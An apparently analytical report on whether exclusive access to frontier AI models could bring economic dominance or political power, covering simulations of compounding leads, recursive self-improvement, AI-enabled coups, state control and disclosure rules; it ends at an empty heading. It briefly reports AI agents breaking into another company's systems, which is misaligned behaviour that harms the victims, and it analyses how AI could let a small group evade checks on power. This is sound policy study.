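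Suppose a model costs $30 billion to build and earns $10 billion a month while it is exclusive, but nothing afterwards. A developer that expected thieves to copy the model after two months would expect to lose $10 billion, so it would not build it. Four months of exclusivity would bring a profit of $10 billion, and twelve months would bring $90 billion. Competitors would spend far more, and might take greater risks, to win $90 billion than to win $10 billion.

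Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, even though a determined foreign government could probably steal their models. This suggests theft hurts profits less than is assumed in the argument. A thief still needs paying customers and chips to run the model, and few American businesses would knowingly buy a stolen model. Stolen models may matter more to governments, which can use them without selling anything.

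Security also doesn't stop rivals from catching up independently. If two developers finish comparable models a month apart, even perfect security gives the winner only one month of exclusive access. Security therefore increases the value of winning most for a developer that is already far ahead. Weak security is also risky, since criminals could steal a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to release.

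### What can excluded firms and states do?

A company that loses access can usually move to another developer or run an open-weight model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones, so companies could still turn to them if the government restricted closed models. Governments can switch too, and the Stimson Center warned that countries that fear losing American AI may choose Chinese AI instead.

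States can also pay for open-weight models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Reed suggested that America's allies fund one that stays slightly behind the leading models. Leicht doubted that the United States would welcome this. If the open model stayed four months behind, American developers would have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it, and American defenders would have only four months to prepare before terrorists and hostile states could use similar abilities. And if the project depended on imitating American models, it would fall further behind once their developers stopped releasing them.

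Building a model that competes with the best is the most expensive option. Leicht guessed that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years. They could afford it together, but he thought no finance ministry would currently pay its share of a project that had no clear customers and that the United States might pressure the group to abandon.

Leicht prefers a trade in which a country offers a developer data-centre sites and energy, and the developer promises it the same models that it sells in the American market. The country needs to offer something like a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years, since developers have little reason to go abroad if building there takes four. As Leicht explains in *Cut Off*, the country can enforce the promise by cutting off the power, which would leave a developer that broke its word with an expensive data centre it could not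 run. If the US government ordered the developer to withhold its models, American companies with money at stake would lobby against the order.

Such a contract protects a country only from being treated worse than American customers. It would not have helped when Anthropic took Fable offline for everyone in June, and it would not provide access to a model reserved for vetted partners. Leicht thinks a country's companies would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China, to get that access. No country had yet made a deal that guaranteed equal access.

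### When a few months are enough

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access works only for a short time, since an open-weight model as capable as Mythos will probably appear within a year. It would prefer that governments focus on making software easier to repair. But it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and AISI also sees the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A restriction succeeds if it lasts long enough for defenders to fix the flaws a model can find, even if everyone gets the model afterwards.

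Temporary exclusivity can also be enough for profit, most obviously in trading, and a developer may be able to renew it. If it finishes a new model every four months and outsiders need six months to match each one, the developer always has at least one model that nobody else can match.

Leicht raised a similar concern about countries in the 80,000 Hours interview. A country with a reliable lead of four to six months, or more realistically twelve, might use that time to advance its research and gain a growing advantage. If a lead did compound this way, an open-weight model that stayed four months behind would not protect the countries that had paid for it, because they would still lack the best model while the leader pulled further ahead.

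## Can a temporary lead become lasting economic dominance?

A lead in AI lasts if being ahead helps the leader more than being behind helps the followers. The leader might use its better model to speed up its research or to earn money for more chips, a feedback effect that widens the gap. Followers can copy what the leader has already worked out, which economists call diffusion. If both effects are proportional to the size of the gap, the gap's yearly growth rate is the feedback rate minus the diffusion rate.

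For example, if feedback were 0.5 a year and diffusion 0.7 (both invented numbers), the gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year and halve in about three and a half years. If the two rates were swapped, the gap would double in the same time. The size of the initial lead doesn't affect whether the gap grows or shrinks.

### A model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this idea to two economic blocs in a world where AI can do any work that people do. The model tracks how far ahead the leading bloc is in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how widely it uses AI), hardware (how much AI it can run) and other capital, such as factories. Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the blocs are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

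In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to profit. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

*x*′ = *ax* + *bz*

*z*′ = *cx* + *dz*

The numbers *a* and *d* measure how the size of each gap affects its own growth. The number *a* is negative if copying tends to close the gap in AI quality, but positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying. The number *d* is negative if saturated markets tend to close the gap in AI use. The number *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and *c* measures how strongly better AI increases use. The gaps close only if *a* + *d* is negative and *ad* is greater than *bc*.

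The second condition can fail even when each gap would close by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* and *d* are both −0.3, so either gap alone would halve in 2.3 years, and that *b* and *c* are both 0.4. Then *ad* is 0.09, which is less than *bc* at 0.16. If the two gaps start equal, each loses 30 per cent a year to diffusion and gains 40 per cent from the other, so both grow by 10 per cent a year. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it does not require AI to contribute to AI research.

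When chips or electricity run short, a bloc can't use as much AI as it would like. The leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, and its income matters more because income pays for hardware. Let *m* be the strength of income's effect on hardware, and *n* the hardware gap's own tendency to close (a negative number). The gaps now close only if *a* + *n* + *m* is negative and *a*(*n* + *m*) is greater than *bm*. A shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead, because the leader can afford to build more hardware than the follower.

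Slow investment only delays the result. The leader's income takes longer to reflect its better technology, but the technology gap keeps widening.

### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead. Investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the other half. The table shows how the income gap had changed after 20 years, with the figure for fast investment first.

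| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

Across all runs, the gap closed in 21 per cent and reached 100-fold in 51 per cent. In the other 28 per cent, it widened so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. If that is right, a few more months of exclusivity would increase a developer's dominance where leads compound, but would not make leads compound where they would otherwise fade.

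The high share of extreme gaps depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, the effect of the technology gap on itself. Sytsma drew *a* from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about five-eighths of the runs began with self-reinforcing AI research (a positive *a*). In this model, a gap with a positive *a* can never close. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Another 80 depended mainly on reinvesting income in hardware, and only two on the development flywheel.

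These counts imply that about 78 per cent of runs with self-reinforcing research reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others. In more than half of the others, the gap closed. A reader who puts the chance of self-reinforcing research at only one in five, but accepts the rest of the model, should expect a 100-fold gap about 20 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also speculative. AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that automated research would quadruple this rate, that half of software progress would matter for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after rivals copied its advances. Quadrupling adds three times the current rate, so the result is 0.53 (3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). But 0.53 is how fast a constant research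 advantage would widen the gap. In the model, *a* multiplies the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows, and the calculation doesn't justify that acceleration.

### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma then asked what a follower could do in the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's supply of chips and its ability to turn income into more hardware. Under containment, the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. The three figures are for weak, medium and strong versions of the policy.

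| | Denial | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing AI research | 3% / 6% / 12% | 0.3% / 0.6% / 0.8% |
| Other causes | 30% / 68% / 93% | 10% / 15% / 19% |

Acting earlier helped most against self-reinforcing research, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower used it early. The follower also had less time in those runs, which reached 100-fold in about ten years on average. Against the other causes, strong denial worked nearly as well when used a little later as when used early.

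The policies failed against self-reinforcing research partly because they were weak. The medium version of denial lowered *a* by 0.04, while the positive values of *a* averaged about 0.25, so research usually remained self-reinforcing. Cutting the leader off from most of its chips would be a much stronger policy.

### What withholding gives up

Sytsma's model describes blocs of countries, and even for them it leaves out important factors. It has no trade in goods, monopolies or AI accidents, and its parameters never change. For example, copying does not become stronger as the gap widens, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that with this effect added, some gaps that grow forever in the model would instead become very large but stay finite. Dropping the assumption that AI can completely replace people would mainly affect how quickly gaps in AI become gaps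 in income.

A company is in a weaker position than a bloc. It can't tax an economy to pay for chips, and it may have to rent them from a competitor. Most of the people who could use its AI are customers rather than employees.

Two of the three routes to dominance depend on wide use. A developer that withholds its model gives up the customer data that the development flywheel needs and the revenue it could have reinvested in hardware. In the illustration with *a* and *d* at −0.3, a developer that learned nothing from use would have a *b* of zero, and its technology gap would halve every 2.3 years.

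The loss of income from withholding access can be serious even for a developer with generous investors. Suppose two developers each receive $20 billion a year from investors, and one also makes $20 billion a year by selling access. If the seller spends this extra money on research, the developer that withholds access must make twice as much progress per dollar to keep up. It might do so for a few years if its private model makes its researchers far more productive, but the seller's income will probably grow as AI improves.

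The third route, in which better AI speeds up AI research, needs no customers. A developer could use its model to build the next one without anyone outside the company knowing that either existed. The argument that withholding leads to dominance therefore depends mostly on this route, which also accounts for nearly all of the extreme gaps in the simulations.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

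If two economies both double every 30 years, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the rest depends on growth speeding up as an economy spends its output on more AI labour. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

Forethought illustrates this with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

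*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Suppose one economy starts at 100 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year, while another starts at 50 and initially grows at 5 per cent. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years, six times after eight and eleven times after nine. After ten years the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth.

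Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading and still outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would still be expensive at first, since no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for instance, would have to learn to make the machines that print advanced chips. But if output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover the loss.

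Diffusion is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. Even if one country had all the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere, and AI would be worth most in combination with them. For example, an American AI company might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany and could build more there. If several American companies competed to give this advice, the factory's owners might keep most of the profit, but a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of it for itself.

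The American government could forbid such sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run but give it a larger share of the world economy later. Overruling companies that wanted the revenue would take the coordinated effort Forethought considers necessary.

A single company would find coordination easier, because it can decide for itself what not to sell, but its size would be an obstacle. In Forethought's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before a rival catches up, it must build more physical capital than everyone else's combined total of about $400 trillion. If it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months, its factories and robots must double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

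Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI could do all human work. At that pace, the company's first $1 trillion would grow to $1.7 trillion in nine months and take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. In a later note, Forethought judged faster doubling more plausible if AI software improved enormously before the company began to build. But the company would still need the first $1 trillion, and selling access to its AI would be an obvious way to raise some of it.

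Even a leader that succeeded might eventually lose its position, because its growth would slow as it approached the limits of technology and others would catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by using its lead to claim new resources, especially solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader that controlled most of the rest would stay ahead even if everyone had the same technology.

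### Can followers copy fast enough?

The spread of ideas to rivals limits a leader less if invention speeds up more than copying does. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and the discussion below it express doubt that leaks and spying would speed up nearly as much as AI progress. Spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal ideas from whole economies, whereas spies in an AI race might have a few years, or months, to steal them from one company, and would still work at human speed.

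The same may apply to lawful imitation. If engineers need six months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and the leader is progressing at ten times today's pace, the leader will meanwhile make as much progress as would take five years today, so the copy may be obsolete before it reaches the market. But this assumes that the engineers have no good AI of their own. If they do, it should speed up copying as well as invention, since a copier has the finished product to learn from. Human speed is therefore a serious limit only for followers whose AI is already much worse than the leader's.

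Kokotajlo also corrected his earlier claim that a leader could stay years ahead by hoarding ideas. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 private ideas and its closest rival discovers 10 a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If AI lets the rival discover 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

He compared the race to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The race follows this pattern if all developers hoard their ideas. In another of his examples, the leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, so its rivals speed up almost as much as it does and its lead in time shrinks.

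A lead of a fixed number of months can become more valuable if AI progress speeds up. If AI doubles in ability every four months, a developer four months ahead has a model twice as capable as its rival's. If ability starts to double every month, the same four-month lead makes its model 16 times as capable. That could be enough to win most of a market, but the leader would have to win it quickly, because a four-month delay would erase its advantage.

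Followers also have a shortcut if the leader sells access. Suppose the leader builds one model, uses it to build a better one, and uses that to build a third, spending $10 billion on each. A rival that buys access to the third could use it to build a fourth without having spent the $30 billion that went into the first three. Self-improving AI might then help the follower more than the leader.

This gives a developer a reason to withhold its model that has little to do with how well it could run its customers' businesses. The better a model is at AI research, the more it helps a rival with access to it. The developer could instead forbid customers to use the model for AI research, though much of that research is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. It could also sell only a weaker model or finished products. Limiting each customer's usage might be enough, because doing the work of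 a whole research department takes a lot of computing power.

The follower's advantage also has limits. The leader has the third model first, so it can start on the fourth sooner. It also knows how it built the third, which a customer can't learn just by using it. And the follower still needs enough chips to train the fourth model, however little it spent on the ideas. The shortcut is most dangerous to a leader whose rivals have as much computing power.

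### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models for much of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described how staff had gone from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May, according to the company.

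OpenAI's researchers have also come to depend on AI. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses that employees got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the researchers had it about five weeks before the first customers did.

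These figures measure how much the researchers use AI, and progress may have sped up much less. AI might write most of the code while people still wait for experiments to finish, or it might write code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with people more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain had taken people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models try to beat the record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people would have achieved a gain of about 4 per cent for that money. Agents have so far made only small contributions.

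*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but mostly takes the low-hanging fruit. An agent may therefore look very productive on a program that nobody has tried to improve, but add little to one that experts have worked on for years, because they have already found the easy improvements. The leading developers' own software probably includes both kinds of program.

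In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used elasticities to estimate whether AI's contributions to AI research could make progress accelerate by itself. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10 per cent better model makes research 5 per cent more productive, which in turn makes the next model 3 per cent better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.6, and their product is 0.3. Each round of improvement is then 30 per cent as large as the last, and the original 10 per cent gain grows to about 14 per cent before the effect dies out. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

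Cunningham and colleagues found in a rough calculation that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad abilities, since AI could become much better at tests of AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work. A developer in that position would have a growing technical lead but might struggle to make money from it. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) explained that AI's abilities had grown rapidly for five years, and that the question was whether to expect them to grow even faster.

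AI research can progress quickly without reinforcing itself, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). Developers may spend a lot on research even if each improvement does little to bring about the next. AI research could also start to reinforce itself before anyone notices an acceleration, and later stop if the difficulty of making new discoveries grows faster than AI's ability to make them.

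The paper also considers several developers at once and finds that progress can be self-reinforcing across the field even if it isn't within any single developer. This could make withholding self-defeating. Suppose that each improvement by one of three developers leads to 0.4 more at every developer that can use it. If all three share, each improvement leads to 1.2 more, and progress accelerates. If one stops sharing but still uses what the others publish, they can no longer build on its discoveries to produce new ones for it to use. Each improvement by the other two then leads to only 0.8 more between them, and each improvement by the developer that withholds leads to only 0.4 more. That developer stays ahead of the other two, but progress no longer accelerates for any of them.

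## Could exclusive access bring political power, and can the state prevent it?

A company can be far richer than its competitors and still have to obey the law. To gain political power, its leaders would have to influence the people who make and enforce the law, or stop depending on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, or a head of state and a few officials. Part of the argument concerns exclusive access, where a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. The AI in question would be far more capable than that of 2025, surpassing the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons research and hacking.

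### How access could narrow

Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer companies at the frontier. It estimated that each year the cost of developing a leading model grows 2.5-fold, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third. On these trends, if a leading model costs $1 billion today, one in two years would cost about $6 billion, but matching today's model would then take only about $110 million. Poorer developers could therefore keep matching earlier leading models without reaching the frontier.

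Automated AI research might also give the first developer to achieve it a growing lead over the rest. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. Or a government might merge the leading projects into one, to pool their chips and keep their work from terrorists and foreign rivals.

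Access could narrow within a company too. Many employees of AI companies can now use the newest models, often with few safety restrictions. Companies will probably limit this access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster, or a head of state could demand one for national security. Researchers need the best model to do their jobs, but if AI takes over those jobs, the company no longer has to give anyone that access. Control of the chips matters as well, because two people with the same model may have very different abilities if one has more computing power. OpenAI's o1 scored about 20 per cent on a mathematics contest with little computing power and about 80 per cent with a lot.

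The paper concedes that some trends work against concentration, but judges them weaker overall. Only four groups trained models near the highest cost of their time between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that followers could use relatively few chips to catch up. Theft may spread the best models, and growing profits may attract new companies.

Catching up became harder for Chinese developers in late 2026. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Tom's Hardware's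 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months. But this only reduces competition from China, and the leading American companies still compete with one another.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who run the state and workers who produce something to tax, and any of them can refuse. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Robert Bork, who was next in line, dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check by replacing people who might refuse with systems that obey one person.

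Ordinary citizens could lose influence more gradually. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the rich and powerful have always depended on other people's labour, and that they would have less reason to pay for public education or support people who had lost their jobs if AI and robots ended that dependence. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers, and many political scientists think this makes it less accountable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so institutions that already work may survive such a change.

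Exclusive access does not by itself remove the need for cooperation. A company can replace its own staff with AI, but only a government can decide to replace the army's soldiers. Legislators, courts and officers could object, and they would have years of public debate to do so unless a war or another emergency shortened it.

Exclusive access could bring influence sooner through better advice. An election has one winner, so good campaign strategy is worth most to a party whose opponents don't have it. The same is true of lobbying and negotiating with a government. If every party and agency had equally good AI advisers, much of the advantage would cancel out. Nobody knows how large the advantage would be even for a sole user, because politics also depends on luck, loyalty and what voters already want.

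A company could also gain political power without breaking any law. If it kept growing faster than the rest of its country's economy, it might eventually own most of the country's resources and effectively become the government. Forethought mentions this possibility but does not analyse it. This scenario depends on the compounding lead discussed in the previous section, and on the state not taxing or breaking up the company in the meantime.

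### Did Mythos confirm the argument?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people thought the predicted narrowing of access had begun. Anthropic alone decided whose software was important enough to defend first, and no law or agreed standard governed its choice. Its partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

The restriction fits Forethought's prediction that the public would get the most dangerous abilities late. But Anthropic shared the model with several powerful companies, some of them its competitors, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. Access also shows little sign of narrowing within companies. For example, thousands of Google employees were using Argon before its release. A better test would be a model that only a handful of executives could use, though outsiders might not find out about it.

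### What a government can do to a developer

A state controls the police and the army, writes the law and can cut off a data centre's electricity. A developer can't hide a building full of chips or move it quickly. Its own government can usually just give an order, while a foreign government has fewer options, such as trade restrictions or sabotage.

The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the state can act against a developer with little force, since the Commerce Department only had to apply existing export controls. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

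The government also has power over chips. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a rule of 19 November requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, even in a third country, if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses.

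All this is strong evidence that a government can stop a developer from selling a model, but weaker evidence that it could stop a developer from secretly using one, because Anthropic had announced Fable and Mythos publicly. The directive also reduced the number of people who could use the models. To prevent exclusive access, a government would have to make a developer share its model, which is harder than making it stop selling the model.

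### When the state controls access

A state that can cut off a developer may also be able to take exclusive access for itself. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, cited two anonymous sources who said that by July the White House was deciding which companies and agencies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that it approved private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

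The June executive order prohibits mandatory licensing of AI models (K&L Gates, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026), but it also creates a classified category of "covered frontier models" under the director of the National Security Agency. Officials reportedly completed the accompanying framework in early August. The government still had not published it in October, so the public could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

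The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes two hypothetical abuses. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate. But either abuse would only require an official to choose who was on a list, not a coup or even an order to replace anybody with AI.

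Government secrecy can also exclude much of the government. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice-President Harry Truman found out only after President Roosevelt's death.

A single national AI project could end the race between American companies, leave more money for safety and make theft harder. But Forethought warns that the government would depend on one supplier, and that there might be nobody outside the project with the expertise to check its work. The project would also lack competitive pressure to share its best models. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

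### What each side loses if talks fail

A developer and a government usually both gain from cooperating. The developer can sell its model and build data centres, and the government gets tax revenue and useful AI. How they divide the gain depends on what each would have without a deal, called its fallback. In the simplest bargaining model, each side gets its fallback plus half of the total gain from cooperating.

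In this illustration, cooperation is worth 100 a year to the two sides together. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Developer's fallback | State's fallback | Developer gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state can use a rival's model | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| No rival has a comparable model | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| The state already depends on the model | 10 | −40 | 75 | 25 |
| The state can seize the model and run it | 0 | 70 | 15 | 85 |

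The situation in June was closest to the first row. Anthropic lost sales while Fable was offline, but the government could use other companies' models and had managed without Fable until a few days earlier. We can therefore learn little from the directive about a government that relies on one developer to run its tax office or air defences.

In the third row, the state would be worse off without a deal than if it had never used the model, because it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Carvalho warns that AI companies could gain political power in this way. By denying access to essential software, they could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country or damage a company they disliked.

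But a developer gets this power by selling access. If it has always kept its model to itself, it has no service to cut off. A developer that wanted influence over a government might therefore do better to sell to everyone until they depended on it. This weakens the link between withholding and political power, though a withheld model could still help its owner in other ways, such as by giving political advice.

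The last row depends on whether the government can run the model without the developer's engineers. If the government seized the company today, the engineers could resign, and the model would soon be out of date. If AI could do their work, seizing the company would become more attractive. Replacing staff with AI might give executives more control over their company, but it could also make the company easier for the state to seize.

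A developer that expected to keep only 15 would have less reason to invest, so the government would like to promise not to seize the model. That promise is hard to believe, because the government would gain more by breaking it once the model was finished. In every row, the developer and the government divide the whole 100 between themselves. A stronger state takes power from the developer without giving competitors, opposition parties or the public access to the model.

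The state is also more than one player. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Committees can demand documents and testimony that neither the president nor a developer wants to release. But it was still unclear in December whether Congress would create a special AI committee, and the president can veto any bill that Congress passes.

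### Could the law make a developer sell?

American companies can generally choose their customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. The company had sold a joint lift ticket with its only local rival for years, but ended the arrangement and refused to sell the rival tickets to its own mountains, even at full retail price. This suggested that it was giving up sales to damage a competitor.

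In *Trinko* (2004), the Court narrowed the exception. A customer complained that the telephone company Verizon gave rival companies poor access to its network. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as near the outer limit of antitrust liability. Verizon had not chosen to share its network in the past and did not sell that kind of access to the public. The Court worried that a duty to share would discourage investment and force judges to set prices and terms.

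The risk of paying triple damages makes cutting off an existing customer more expensive. Windsurf might have had an argument based on *Aspen Skiing*, since Anthropic had been selling it access at ordinary prices. But it would have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, which is difficult when OpenAI and Google sell similar models. A model that its developer has never sold is more like Verizon's network. The law may even encourage developers to withhold their models, because a developer that never starts selling can't be sued for stopping. Antitrust lawsuits are also slow. About seven years passed between the end of the Aspen ticket and the Supreme Court's decision, while an AI lead may last less than a year.

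*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes a stronger duty, modelled on the rules for railways and telephone companies. A developer could not unfairly discriminate between customers in price, speed or quality, cut them off for competing with it, or use their data to copy their products. Many businesses would benefit from this protection, since businesses paid more than $37 billion for model access in 2025, three times as much as the year before.

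This rule would make it unprofitable for a developer to favour its own products over those of paying customers. It has a similar loophole, because a developer that sells to nobody would comply by treating every customer equally. Legislators could close the loophole by requiring a developer to sell any model it uses in its own products, but they would have to decide whether a trading desk or a research laboratory counts as a product. The rule would also need a safety exception to allow releases like Google's, which gave Argon to defenders first, but a developer could use that exception as an excuse to exclude a rival.

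The duty was still a proposal when Ramzanali and Wheeler published it in May 2026. They thought that the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which already sets limits on large platforms' treatment of the businesses that depend on them, would suit AI well. But the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI.

### Finding out what a developer has

A rule requiring access can't be enforced for a model that outsiders don't know about, so Forethought recommends that developers disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. If publishing this would help criminals, the developer should still tell a large number of its employees, government officials, legislators from every major party and independent experts. Such disclosure would make secrecy less valuable, because others could intervene before a developer's lead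 became too large.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. It might force a developer to reveal ideas that rivals could use, or alarm those rivals into moving faster. The developer also has to trust the government. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* advises developers to get legal and technical protection against further disclosure before they give federal officials early access to a model. A developer with something to hide may understate what its model can do.

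Independent auditors can make such a lie harder to sustain. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed might notice a model missing from a company's reports. But if the company admits them voluntarily, it can remove them or decide what they see. An auditor may also be unable to judge a model far more advanced than any it has used. Forethought suggests that companies should also protect whistleblowers, but this would help only while a company still employed enough people to notice a problem.

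The law requires much less than this. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large AI developers must send a state agency summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company could comply without revealing that only three people had access to its best model. The federal early-access programme is officially voluntary, and because its rules are classified, legislators and the public have little way to check it.

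### How many institutions should share a model?

A developer could give dangerous capabilities to several trusted institutions without making them public. In this illustration, each institution with exclusive access has a 5 per cent chance of trying to abuse it for political power, and succeeds only if all the others join in. Each also has a 1 per cent chance of letting criminals get the model.

| Institutions with access | Chance of a successful abuse of power | Chance that criminals get the model |
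|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 10% |

Two institutions would be safest if both outcomes were equally bad, and three if an abuse of power were ten times worse. Either way, the largest gain comes from adding the second institution. This assumes the institutions are independent. Two agencies that take orders from the same president may be little safer than one. An opposition party or a legislature would be a better check, although some members might leak secrets for political reasons.

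Forethought recommends different rules for different AI abilities. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone, because it does little direct harm and is most dangerous when one side has it alone. Defenders of critical systems should get hacking abilities first. Only a few public bodies should handle military research, but several branches of government should oversee it. These institutions would also need enough computing power to run the models they were given.

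Sharing access to a model would directly reduce the value of exclusive access, so a developer may resist it. A government could require sharing as a condition of a contract, but it would then need to stop its own leaders from keeping the model to themselves, perhaps by giving the legislature access under the same contract.

### Spreading ownership instead of access

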